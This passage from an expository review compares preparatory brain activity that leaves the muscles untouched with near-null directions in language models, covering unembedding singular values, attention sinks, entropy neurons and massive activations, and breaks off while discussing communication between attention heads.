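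Ames and Churchland suggest that activity for the right arm lies in dimensions that are null for the left arm's muscles, and vice versa. The two readers in the earlier example, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), are related in the same way. The brain may not need a special mechanism to keep the two arms' signals separate, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

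Ames and Churchland tested whether a simple readout could separate the signals by training decoders to predict one arm's muscle activity while that arm cycled. The decoders accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance. They also correctly predicted little activity in the same muscles when the other arm cycled, without having been trained on that case. This shows that a weighted sum could keep the arms separate, but not that the spinal cord uses one. A decoder fitted to one arm's movements tends to give little weight to patterns that rarely occur during them. The decoders also used activity from both hemispheres, and Ames and Churchland warn against treating such weights as a map of the anatomy.

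Their proposal predicts that if the resting arm's muscles contract slightly, neural activity should at the same time move slightly into that arm's dimensions. They did not test this, which would require recording the muscles and many neurons together.

It is also unclear what uses the activity in the hemisphere that is not driving the moving arm. Ames and Churchland doubt that this activity reaches the arm through uncrossed connections, for which there is little evidence. The activity may be a copy of the other hemisphere's signals that helps coordinate the arms or transfer a skill between them. Or the two hemispheres may compute each movement together, in which case each is a reader of the other. But it is then hard to explain why inactivating motor cortex on one side mainly impairs the opposite limbs.

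### What V2 picks up from V1

Researchers have also estimated how much of one brain area's activity is related to activity in another. Semedo (2018) did this in his doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain*, whose main result he and his colleagues published in 2019. He analysed recordings from two visual areas, V1 and V2, in three anaesthetized macaques that were shown moving striped patterns, each repeated 400 times. He subtracted the average response to each pattern and examined how the remaining fluctuations in the two areas were related.

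He used reduced-rank regression, which Wu and Pillow (2026), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, describe as a way to find a low-dimensional linear mapping between many inputs and many outputs. Let each row of X hold the fluctuations of the V1 neurons in one 100-millisecond period, and the same row of Y those of the V2 neurons. The model is

Y = XB + E, with rank(B) = m

where B contains the weights and E is whatever the model fails to predict. Limiting the rank to m means that the predictions can depend on only m different weighted sums of V1 activity. The researcher looks for the smallest m that predicts new data about as well as an unrestricted model.

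Suppose three V1 neurons have rates a, b and c, and four V2 neurons respond to a + b, 2(a + b), c and a + b + c. The four responses depend on only two quantities, a + b and c, so m is 2. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change any V2 response. Semedo calls this kind of change in V1 activity a private dimension, and calls the set of dimensions that do predict V2 activity a communication subspace.

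To find out whether V2 was unusual, he set aside some V1 neurons as a second target, matched to the V2 neurons in number and firing rate. The remaining V1 neurons predicted 15.2 per cent of the variance in V2 and 12.9 per cent in the V1 target. These figures are low, but simulations suggest that random variation in spiking would limit even a correct model to roughly this level. A small number of V1 dimensions was enough to predict V2, while predicting the V1 target took more. Low dimensionality in V2's own activity did not explain this difference.

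The V1 dimensions that best predicted V2 activity differed from those in which V1 varied most and from those that predicted the other V1 neurons. V1 neurons therefore share some fluctuations with one another that have little or no counterpart in V2. The dimensions that predicted V2 while a pattern was on the screen also differed from those that predicted it during spontaneous activity.

However, as with the regression from premotor to primary motor cortex, a good prediction does not prove that one area reads the other. A third area could drive both, and V2 also sends signals back to V1. Semedo found that V1 tended to lead V2 early in the response, but V2 led later. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* calls what the regression finds in simultaneous activity an "additive interaction subspace" rather than a "communication subspace". Private dimensions are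 also private only for the 15 to 31 V2 neurons in the analysis. V2 neurons that responded to a different part of the visual field had a different relationship with V1.

### Preparation across the mouse brain

*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* extended the search for null dimensions to much of the brain. Mice watched moving stripes whose speed fluctuated slightly. They had to keep still for 3 to 15.5 seconds, until the speed rose and stayed higher, and then lick a spout. The researchers recorded 15,406 units in 51 brain regions of 15 trained mice.

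Brief rises in speed changed the firing of some neurons in most of these regions, even when the mice did not move, but no cells responded in the brainstem nuclei that control the mouth and tongue. This is useful evidence because the researchers recorded from the reader itself instead of inferring its response from fitted weights.

Just before a lick, activity in every region where the analysis was reliable lay mainly in movement-null dimensions, those at right angles to the patterns that most resembled activity in the licking nuclei. Just after the lick began, activity in the null dimensions dropped sharply in most regions that had shown preparatory activity, and activity in the movement dimensions rose almost simultaneously across the brain.

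In frontal cortex and several deeper regions, visual evidence and preparation shared the same main null dimension. The brain evidently uses this evidence, because two brief rises in speed within a quarter of a second made a lick more likely than their separate effects would predict. In many regions, the neural response to the second rise was also stronger than the response to the first. The first rise must therefore affect later processing, although it has no immediate effect on the tongue. The recordings do not show which regions pass this information to which others.

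Training can also change what a region responds to. In mice that had seen the same stripes but were rewarded at random, the researchers found that frontal motor cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a deep brain structure involved in selecting actions) did not respond prominently to changes in speed. A signal from the visual system may therefore be null for a region before learning and potent afterwards.

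### Readers in the spinal cord and the muscles

Preparation also occurs outside the brain. Prut and Fetz found it in spinal interneurons of monkeys waiting to flex or extend the wrist. In a review of this and related work, *Roles of primate spinal interneurons in preparation and execution of voluntary hand*, Fetz, Perlmutter and colleagues (2002) report that about a third of the interneurons tested changed their firing during the delay, although the muscles stayed silent. The changes were usually absent when the monkey went on to move in the wrong direction, which suggests that they are part of the plan rather than just a side effect of waiting.

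About two-thirds of the changes were decreases, which Fetz and colleagues think may reflect a general suppression of the spinal cord that holds the movement back. Suppression may not be the whole explanation. They also describe spinal motor neurons as receiving a continuous mixture of excitation and inhibition from interneurons, with the balance shifting when a muscle has to contract. If the changes during the delay preserved that balance, they would cancel at the motor neurons. A cortical signal could then be potent for the interneurons but null for the muscles. Recordings from one interneuron at a time cannot show whether the changes cancel.

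Some effects of preparing a movement may appear only when something disturbs the waiting limb. Papaioannou and Dimitriou (2021), in *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation*, found such an effect in people's muscle spindles, which are sensors inside a muscle that respond when it stretches. Spindles have their own motor nerves, called the fusimotor system, which can change their sensitivity without making the muscle contract.

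Papaioannou and Dimitriou recorded from eight spindle nerve fibres in six people who were waiting to move a hand towards a target. About 80 milliseconds after the target appeared, the fibres began to fire less if the planned movement would stretch their muscle, but not if it would shorten it. The hand did not move during the delay, and the electrical activity of the muscles showed no matching change.

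In a second experiment, 14 people held the handle of a robot that pushed their arm at the end of the delay. A sudden stretch normally triggers a spinal reflex, which appeared in the muscle recordings 25 to 50 milliseconds after the push. After a long delay, the reflex in a chest muscle was weaker when the person was preparing a movement that would stretch that muscle. This difference disappeared when the muscle was already working against a load. A slower reflex, which involves the brain, depended on the planned movement with or without a load.

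A weaker reflex helps here because a stretch reflex resists lengthening and would hinder the planned movement. *Human muscle spindles are wired to function as controllable signal-processing devices* explains that changing the spindles' sensitivity can alter a muscle's stiffness during movement without altering its force during preparation. This resembles the gain account of eye pursuit, in which preparation has no visible effect until a second input arrives. The change in spindle firing may also affect the movement itself. In the small sample of wrist muscles, each extra spike per second late in the delay period was associated with reaching top speed 3 milliseconds later.

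These findings rule out the idea that preparation stays in the cortex, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that preparatory activity in cortex is null for muscle contraction. They also show that a muscle should not be treated as a single reader, since the fibres that produce force can stay quiet while the sensors beside them change their firing. Neither the spinal nor the spindle recordings included motor cortex, so it is unclear whether preparatory activity there drives both changes or whether they come from another pathway into the spinal cord.

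*Autogenic spinal excitatory circuit ensures skilled hand movements in primates* (Kim, Tomatsu and colleagues, 2026) identifies spinal interneurons in macaques that receive signals from sensors in the hand muscles and excite those same muscles. This is one route by which altered spindle signals could reach the muscles. The activity in this loop was closely tied to muscle output, so the result does not show what the loop does while a muscle is silent.

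### A lasting shift without a known reader

Sun and colleagues found a preparatory signal whose reader is harder to identify. Two monkeys reached for targets while holding a device that could push the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. During learning, the device pushed only on reaches to one of 12 targets, and the monkeys gradually learned to compensate.

Part of the change in preparatory activity matched what the monkeys had learned. In dimensions that predicted the force of the hand at the start of the reach, activity changed for the trained target and its neighbours. This activity returned to its original pattern once the researchers removed the force they had been applying and the monkeys went back to reaching normally. Along another dimension, at right angles to these, activity shifted by a similar amount for all 12 targets, even those for which the reach had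 not changed. Most of this shift remained after the reaches had returned to normal.

The direction of the shift depended on what the monkey had learned. Opposite forces at the same target produced shifts in nearly opposite directions, while forces learned at targets 90 degrees apart produced shifts nearly at right angles. Preparatory activity on a single trial was enough to identify which force the monkey had learned. When the same force was brought back, the monkeys relearned it faster than they had first learned it, and their activity moved a shorter distance along the shifted dimension. In one monkey, the distance that activity moved along this dimension during learning or relearning accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in how many trials the monkey needed to adapt.

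Sun and colleagues suggest that the shift acts as an index that keeps memories of different forces apart. The reader could be motor cortex itself a moment later, if a different starting state leads to different activity during the reach. Their evidence fits this idea but is correlational. A shift that accompanied the memory but was not used by anything in the brain could also persist after the force had gone and predict faster relearning. The shift may also still affect the muscles, even though it is at right angles to the force-predictive dimensions, because the researchers identified those dimensions from correlations with the hand's force.

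A later experiment identified one source of such activity, but not what reads it. Israely, Ninou and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, blocked signals leaving the cerebellum while monkeys learned to reach against a similar force. The monkeys' preparatory activity changed, and they adapted less well, correcting their reaches less after each error. Yet the researchers' decoder, which used preparatory activity to tell whether the force was on, was more accurate than when the cerebellum was working normally.

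An experimenter could test whether anything reads the uniform shift by reversing it after the monkey's reaches have returned to normal, leaving other activity as it was, and then bringing the force back. If the monkey no longer relearned faster than it had first learned, some part of the brain must have been using the shift.

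## Directions a language model's output layer ignores

A language model's unembedding, which turns the residual stream into token scores, corresponds to the muscles. Researchers inspected its weights and found directions in the stream that barely affect the scores but have other uses in the model.

### A null space that counting does not require

The unembedding of the smallest GPT-2 model maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 token scores. It has more outputs than inputs, so it need not have any null dimensions, unlike a linear readout from motor cortex to the muscles, which has fewer outputs than inputs.

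Researchers look for weak directions with the singular value decomposition, which writes the unembedding matrix W as a sum:

W = σ₁a₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in the stream, and each aᵢ is a pattern of changes across the token scores. All have length 1, the v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the a's. Adding one unit of vᵢ to the stream changes the scores by σᵢaᵢ, where σᵢ is the singular value. If σᵢ is zero, the direction is exactly null, and if σᵢ is small, adding vᵢ barely changes the scores.

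For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, x and y, and the vocabulary has three tokens:

tea = x + 0.1y
coffee = x − 0.1y
gravel = −2x

Here the singular directions are the x and y axes. Raising x by 1 changes the scores by (1, 1, −2), a distance of 2.45. Raising y by 1 changes them by (0.1, −0.1, 0), a distance of 0.14, so the y direction is nearly null.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values of GPT-2's output matrix drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th of 768. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no effect on the scores. The matrix has more outputs than inputs, so its shape does not force it to ignore any direction. Training made it nearly ignore these, although this reduces the range of scores the model can express.

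Other models have no such clear boundary. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied Meta's LLaMA 2 models and called the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", a cut-off set by convention. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) examined ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families and found no break at the 5 per cent mark. The squared singular values below it averaged 0.31 to 0.41 times the mean for all directions. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the 205 directions below the mark had singular values near zero. The term "near-null" therefore covers both a dozen directions that GPT-2's output layer almost ignores and a couple of hundred in newer models that are merely weak.

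### Small changes in score, large changes in prediction

A direction that barely moves the scores can still change the prediction, because the probabilities depend on differences between scores. Suppose x is 2 and y is 0. Tea and coffee both score 2, gravel scores −4, and the model gives tea and coffee almost exactly 50 per cent each. Raising y by 1 makes tea 55 per cent likely and coffee 45. Raising x by 1 instead moves the scores 17 times as far, but leaves tea and coffee equally likely.

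Xu found the same thing in real models. Xu ran each model on 1,024 passages of web text and replaced the part of its final state in the weakest 5 per cent of directions with an average from other passages. For comparison, Xu also made random changes of the same length. The changes in the weak directions moved the scores less than the random ones did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. They changed which token was most likely in 25 to 48 per cent of passages, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for random changes.

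The reason is the same as in the example. The weak directions hold several times their proportionate share of the difference between the two most likely tokens, while most of the vocabulary hardly varies along them. However, about a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra damage to prediction, and the median text had little or none.

In these models, the weakest 5 per cent of directions are nearly null if every token counts equally, but they can decide between two close candidates, so they are not the null space of the output stage. Xu did not test GPT-2, whose dozen directions with almost no effect on the output may be closer to null.

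### The first token

Cancedda began with an idea similar to the null-space explanation of preparation. A model might store information for much later use in the dark directions, where it would interfere least with predicting the next token. If those directions held only noise, removing them should not harm the model's performance.

Removing the directions that the output layer ignores made the model's predictions much worse. Cancedda filtered the output of one early feed-forward layer in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and measured the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. The loss stayed high until the filter let through the last 5 per cent of directions.

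The main reason was the first token, a fixed marker that opens every text. An attention head has to spread a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even if none of them holds anything useful to it. When none does, the head puts most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The early feed-forward layer produces this effect by adding a very long vector to the first token's stream. The vector is almost entirely dark, meaning the unembedding would hardly respond to it, but it attracts attention from heads in the following layers until the last few layers erase it.

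To test this, Cancedda swapped the dark parts of the stream between texts, position by position. The first token's stream is the same in every text because nothing comes before it, so the swap changed every position except the first. The last 5 per cent of directions then no longer had a special effect on the loss, but they did when the filter applied to the first token alone. With the dark directions kept, removing another 25 per cent of the model's directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

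Cancedda concluded that the dark directions mainly support the attention sink rather than store long-range information. The evidence for this is strong for average loss on ordinary text in one family of models. But an average can hide a function that matters only at a few points in a text, such as when the model has to retrieve a particular name.

### Changing the length of the vector

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Stolfo and colleagues examined six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that have unusually large output weights but very little direct effect on the scores. Training penalizes large weights, so it should have shrunk these unless they were useful. The six neurons write almost entirely into the dozen near-null directions. They are called entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the prediction,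 which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

They do this through normalization, which rescales the stream before the unembedding. In a simplified version, the model divides the stream by its length. Suppose token A scores 3x and token B always scores 0, so the unembedding ignores y completely.

| State (x, y) | Divided by | Result | Scores of A and B | Probability of A |
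|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) | 3 and 0 | 95% |
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 and 0 | 86% |
| (3, 4) | 3, the old length | (1, 1.33) | 3 and 0 | 95% |

Adding 4 to y makes the vector longer, so normalization shrinks x. A is still the more likely token, but its probability is lower. In the last row, dividing by the vector's original length removes the effect.

Normalization is therefore a reader of the vector's length, and it has no fixed null space. If the stream is s and a neuron adds v, then

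‖s + v‖² = ‖s‖² + 2s·v + ‖v‖²

Adding a small v at right angles to s hardly changes the length, because the squared length, |s|² + 2s·v + |v|², grows only by the tiny last term. If s already has a component along v, the middle term makes a larger difference. Whether a small change is null for normalization therefore depends on the state it is added to, which is not true of the weighted sums used for muscles. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) cites evidence that the near-null directions hold a substantial part of the stream's length, so a neuron can often change the length by adding to or subtracting from what is already there. The same study found that some learned patterns of activity in these directions strongly shift the model's confidence, while others barely affect it.

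Stolfo and colleagues tested the route through normalization with a comparison much like the one in the last row of the table. They fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss, first letting normalization respond and then holding its scale constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For the entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in several other models, but the share of the effect that passes through normalization varies. According to Xu, it is about 80 per cent in GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and about 40 per cent in Pythia.

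A more drastic test is to remove normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to divide by a constant instead of by a quantity that depends on the stream. Fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their averages raised the loss in the original medium-sized model but had no effect in the retrained one. Retraining itself may explain some of this change, because the effect also shrank in a model retrained with normalization. The models without normalization were overconfident, which fits the idea that entropy neurons normally lower confidence, but Baroni and colleagues suspect that other causes contributed.

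In their models, the attention sink also did not seem to depend heavily on a long vector. The first token's vector no longer grew to several times the length of the others, but the share of heads that gave it at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 per cent.

Lower confidence is useful when the model might be wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 100-token passages, each followed by an exact repeat. During the repeat, the model can copy, so it becomes very confident, and one entropy neuron becomes more active. When the researchers kept this neuron from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. On ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large losses when the model was confident and wrong.

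It is less clear whether entropy neurons explain why models differ in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights. It concludes that these neurons cannot account for the difference in confidence. This conclusion may be too strong, since neurons with similar weights could still be active at different times.

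### Using a passage or relying on memory

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) also linked entropy neurons to whether a model copies information from the text or uses facts stored in its weights. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the weak directions matter for this choice in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the 4,096 dimensions in each model, the researchers took the 205 with the weakest effect on the scores.

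In the first experiment, each model read 64 random tokens and then the same 64 again. Normally it copies the second half almost perfectly. The researchers swapped the weak-direction parts of the residual stream between sequences, at the same position, in four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen, swaps starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 reduced copying accuracy almost to zero. The drop was smaller in Llama.

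Any large disturbance might impair copying, so for each group of layers they also exchanged a control band of directions from the middle of the range. They chose the band so that exchanging it raised the loss on ordinary text as much as exchanging the weak directions did, to within 0.01. The band often had to be much larger than 205 directions. The control left copying largely intact in Qwen, and in Llama it reduced accuracy less than exchanging the weak directions did.

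The second experiment used real questions. In two data sets, NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, each question came with a passage altered to support a false answer. For example, one passage named Gyanendra of Nepal as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. The model could give the answer in the passage or the correct answer stored from training, Paul Hogan. Three other data sets asked yes-or-no questions with no passage, so the model had to use stored facts. The researchers shuffled the weak-direction parts between positions within the same text, in layers 20 to 23, and again matched the control for its effect on ordinary text.

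The table gives the share of questions on which the model assigned the tested answer a higher probability than the alternative. The tested answer is the passage's answer for the first two data sets and the true answer for the others.

| Data set | Qwen, intact | Qwen, control | Qwen, weak directions | Llama, intact | Llama, control | Llama, weak directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
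| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen, shuffling the weak directions made the model much less likely to prefer the passage's answer but barely changed its recall of stored facts. The control had nearly the opposite effect, although it shuffled 2,648 directions. Llama showed the same pattern more weakly in these layers. The effect on Llama was larger in layers 16 to 19, where its preference for the passage's answer on NQ-Swap fell to 0.54, compared with 0.88 for the control. Shuffling only the weakest 32 directions in layers 20 to 23 still lowered Qwen's score on NQ-Swap from 0.88 to 0.76, and shuffling 64 lowered it to 0.63.

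Two explanations from the earlier work do not fit these results. The researchers left the first token alone, so they did not disturb the attention sink there. They also restored each vector to its original length after every change, so the shuffling did not act by changing vector length.

Qwen seems to have lost access to the passage and shifted toward generally plausible answers. The score of 0.22 might suggest that it used memorized information instead of the passage, but the remembered answer and an unrelated answer of the same kind became more likely by almost the same amount.

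The comparison between passages and stored facts is slightly uneven, which could exaggerate the selectivity. Shuffling between positions mixes up more material in a long passage than in a one-line question, and a model that answers from a passage depends more on what each position contains. This would not explain why the control had a different pattern in Qwen, or why exchanging the weak directions between sequences, while keeping them at the same positions, also disrupted copying.

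Kuleshova and colleagues also made both models follow the passage more often by strengthening the weak-direction part of the stream relative to the rest, and less often by weakening it. In Llama, the benefit peaked at a modest strength and then declined. The proportion of the stream's length in these directions predicted, with only moderate accuracy, whether a model's summary or answer was faithful to its source. The same measure did little better than guessing when computed from an equal number of directions taken from the middle of the range or chosen at random.

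No one knows what happens between the middle layers and the output. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that the weak directions influence which earlier tokens the attention heads attend to. Some of what the shuffle changed may also persist to the last layer, where Xu's results show that the weak directions can determine the choice between close candidates. The small effect on stored facts makes this more direct route less likely to be the main cause, but the experiment did not rule it out.

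The weak directions do affect the output in the last layers, where exchanging them made prediction much worse in general. By the final layer they account for 58 per cent of the stream's length in Llama and 77 per cent in Qwen. Their contribution to the scores is 25 per cent as large as the scores in Llama and 11 per cent in Qwen.

### Measuring from the predicted token

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) started with the weights for the one token that a model was about to predict, rather than ranking directions by their effect on all the scores. Guda then added the directions in which the stream varied most from prompt to prompt. Across 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the resulting region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-word answer, and this number did not grow with the width of the stream.

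The remaining thousands of dimensions are only weakly aligned with the predicted token, yet disturbing them disrupted the models' text. Weak alignment is expected, because a token's score is a single weighted sum. All but one dimension must therefore be null for that token, and the rest surely include directions that affect other tokens' scores. The interventions are more informative. Disturbing the most variable directions near the prediction changed the output at once, while disturbing the next most variable group changed it several tokens later. A direction's importance for the current token is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the whole text.

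### How far the comparison with preparation goes

Preparatory activity and the weak directions in the middle layers both have little effect on the output stage, but later internal steps use them. On the initial-state account, the later step is motor cortex activity during the movement. In Qwen, it is probably attention heads in later layers, though nobody has identified which ones. A researcher who judged either signal only by its immediate effect on the output would wrongly dismiss it.

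Motor cortex stays connected to the muscles during the wait before a movement, so a plan in output-potent dimensions could move the arm too soon. A transformer does not have this timing problem, because the unembedding is applied only after the last layer. A middle layer could write its results into the directions that affect the logits most without producing a token early. Using directions that affect the logits only weakly may still help to limit interference, because what a layer writes can persist to the end. But later layers can also erase it, as they do with the first token's vector, so a model does not need a null space to hold back its output.

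The gain account of eye pursuit describes entropy neurons better than cancellation does, because these neurons change the strength of a response that other parts of the stream determine. But there is no waiting period, because the neurons are in the last layer and normalization immediately reflects their activity.

The activity may also differ in content. Preparatory activity is specific to the coming reach. If the weak directions in Qwen mainly control which tokens the attention heads attend to, they would help the model find the answer in the passage but would not encode a preliminary version of it. Other directions would carry the answer to the output.

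## What later layers and later token positions read

Later attention heads and feed-forward layers also read from the residual stream, before the unembedding does. A direction is unread in the strict sense only if none of these components reads it, including the attention heads that read from earlier positions when the model processes later tokens.

### The strict definition

An attention head reads the stream through three matrices. The query matrix W_Q produces a vector at the current position, and the head compares it with the vectors that the key matrix W_K produces at this and every earlier position. The better the match, the more attention a position gets. The value matrix W_V determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. A feed-forward layer reads through an input matrix, W_in. Once a layer has written to the stream, a direction v is strictly unread from then on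 if

W_Q v = W_K v = W_V v = W_in v = 0 in every later layer, and W_U v = 0

where W_U is the unembedding. The condition also covers later tokens, because they can reach the stream at this position only through its keys and values.

In a model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions and whose heads each have a value matrix with 128 rows, one value matrix leaves at least 3,968 dimensions unread, and two together leave at least 3,840. The value matrices of 32 heads have 4,096 rows in total, so together they read every dimension unless some rows are linear combinations of others. A feed-forward input matrix usually has three or four times as many rows as the stream has dimensions, so a single one normally reads every dimension.

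A strictly unread direction would therefore exist only if training had made the null spaces of all these matrices share a direction. In practice, directions are only approximately unread, so it is more useful to measure how weakly each matrix responds to them.

One form of normalization, LayerNorm, creates an exact exception. As Ferrando and colleagues describe it, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the stream's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Adding 5 to every entry changes neither the differences from the average nor the standard deviation, so the direction (1, 1, …, 1) is strictly unread in a model that applies LayerNorm before every read. Llama models skip the subtraction and have no such direction. Normalization is usually an additional reader of any other direction, as it is with entropy neurons.

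### Coordinates that most weights play down

In many transformers, a few of the stream's coordinates take values several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, mostly at the first token. Researchers call these massive activations. The long vector that Cancedda traced to an early feed-forward layer is very likely an example. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) investigates why these values survive through so many layers, any of which could in principle subtract them.

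Their measure of "read-blindness" compares the weight that a matrix gives to one coordinate with the weight it gives to the others. Let r be the sum of the squared weights on that coordinate, divided by the average of this sum over all coordinates. The score is

1 / (1 + r)

A coordinate with average weight scores 0.5, and one with no weight scores 1. A coordinate that scores 0.75 still has a third of the average squared weight.

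The researchers trained three Llama-style models, with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, and a Qwen3-style model with 1.7 billion. Each model had five to ten massive coordinates. The median score of these coordinates varied by model, and the table shows the range. A separation of 1 means that every massive coordinate scored higher than every other coordinate, and 0 means no overall difference. For the two output matrices, the score measures how weakly a block can write to a coordinate.

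| Matrix | Score | Share of average squared weight | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.70 to 0.78 | 28 to 43% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Queries | 0.63 to 0.66 | 52 to 59% | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Keys | 0.53 to 0.59 | 69 to 89% | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Feed-forward inputs | 0.59 to 0.66 | 52 to 69% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Attention output (writes) | 0.49 to 0.51 | 96 to 104% | −0.82 to −0.15 |
| Feed-forward output (writes) | 0.49 | 104% | −0.88 to −0.46 |

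The value matrices and feed-forward inputs separate the massive coordinates from the rest almost completely, but "blindness" overstates this. A coordinate with a third of the average squared weight still has about 58 per cent of the typical weight, so if its value is 100 times the typical one, it contributes about 58 times as much as an ordinary coordinate. Each coordinate's score also comes from the layer that gives it the least weight, so a typical layer gives it more. The comparison between coordinates is still fair because the researchers scored them all this way.

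The evidence for keys is weaker on this measure but stronger on a second one, the fraction of a coordinate that lies in the directions a matrix responds to least. For the massive coordinates, this fraction was 60 to 67 per cent in the key matrices, and the separation was 0.84 to 1.00. Both results can hold if the key matrices respond strongly to the rest of the coordinate. For example, if 60 per cent of a coordinate gets almost no response but its total squared weight is still 80 per cent of the average, the other 40 per cent must get about twice the average response.

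Both kinds of block can write to the massive coordinates about as easily as to any others, and on real text they made larger changes there than elsewhere. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that massive activations can persist because the blocks keep adding to coordinates whose current values barely affect what the blocks compute.

Their statement that no later layer reduces these values does not hold for every model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in seven Llama and Qwen models, one or a few blocks near the end cancel the massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the fourth of 64 blocks creates the activations and the 62nd removes them. Read-blindness can explain at most how the activations persist through the layers in between.

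### Training order and forced reading

Sun and colleagues attribute massive activations mainly to early feed-forward layers, which act as amplifiers when their input points in a particular direction. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues checked whether read-blindness or amplification appeared first in their 1.28-billion-parameter model, using 21 checkpoints from 20,000 training steps. By step 2,300, read-blindness in the feed-forward inputs clearly distinguished the coordinates that would become massive. The strength of the amplifier did so only by step 4,500. They acknowledge that this order does not show that read-blindness causes the amplification. One measure may also pick up a gradual change sooner than the other.

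They then retrained the model with an orthogonal weight matrix in one read pathway, so that the matrix had to respond equally to every coordinate. In some runs they also froze the weights.

| Version | Massive coordinates | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2,270 |
| Value matrices orthogonal and frozen | 7 | 2,080 |
| Value matrices orthogonal but trainable | 10 | 2,120 |
| Feed-forward inputs orthogonal and frozen | 11 | 681 |

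Massive activations appeared in every version, although freezing the feed-forward inputs made the largest one much smaller. Part of that drop may come from having fewer trainable weights. The researchers conclude that read-blindness shifts to other matrices when they remove it from one, but their scores give only limited support for this. With the value matrices forced open, the feed-forward score rose from 0.63 to 0.64, while the query score fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in the frozen version and to 0.64 in the trainable one. The clearest increase was in the key score, which rose from 0.55 to 0.63 when the feed-forward inputs were frozen. No version opened all the pathways at once, so massive activations might still depend on some remaining read-blindness.

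### What the massive coordinates are for

Removing these coordinates can reduce a model's accuracy, so they are not truly unread. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the four largest activations in a small GPT model to zero, and its accuracy fell from 63 to 26 per cent. Zeroing four random activations made almost no difference. They also cite an earlier finding that replacing massive activations with their averages over many texts does little harm. The model therefore depends on the values being present but hardly on their varying between texts, and a constant value cannot carry information about a particular text.

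Later layers seem to read massive activations mainly through the keys. Sun and colleagues showed that normalization turns every token with massive activations into nearly the same vector, because a few huge entries dwarf the rest. The resulting keys usually lie in one or two dimensions. Heads whose queries match those keys have a fixed place to put spare attention, which produces the attention sink described in the previous section. This fits the mixed result in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' models, where the keys respond little to much of each massive coordinate but may respond strongly to the rest.

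Massive activations are one way to provide such a constant, but a model can do without them. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with other kinds of normalization, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520. The attention sinks remained, and the models predicted text about equally well. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations do not form if the architecture has explicit, learnable bias parameters for attention.

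A constant can also affect feed-forward layers. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied the average direction of the stream in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, excluding the first 16 positions, which include the attention sink. This direction acts through the weights of most feed-forward neurons to hold them below their firing threshold. Removing it at one layer made strong activations about nine times as common. Removing it at eight positions had 54 times as much effect on the model's predictions 32 tokens later as a random change of the same size, but did not make those predictions consistently worse.

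### Narrow channels between attention heads

A head can ignore nearly all of the stream and still receive a specific message from an earlier head. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such messages in the weights of the smallest GPT-2. They started from a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. If W₁ is the matrix through which one head writes and W₂ the matrix through which a later head reads, the score is

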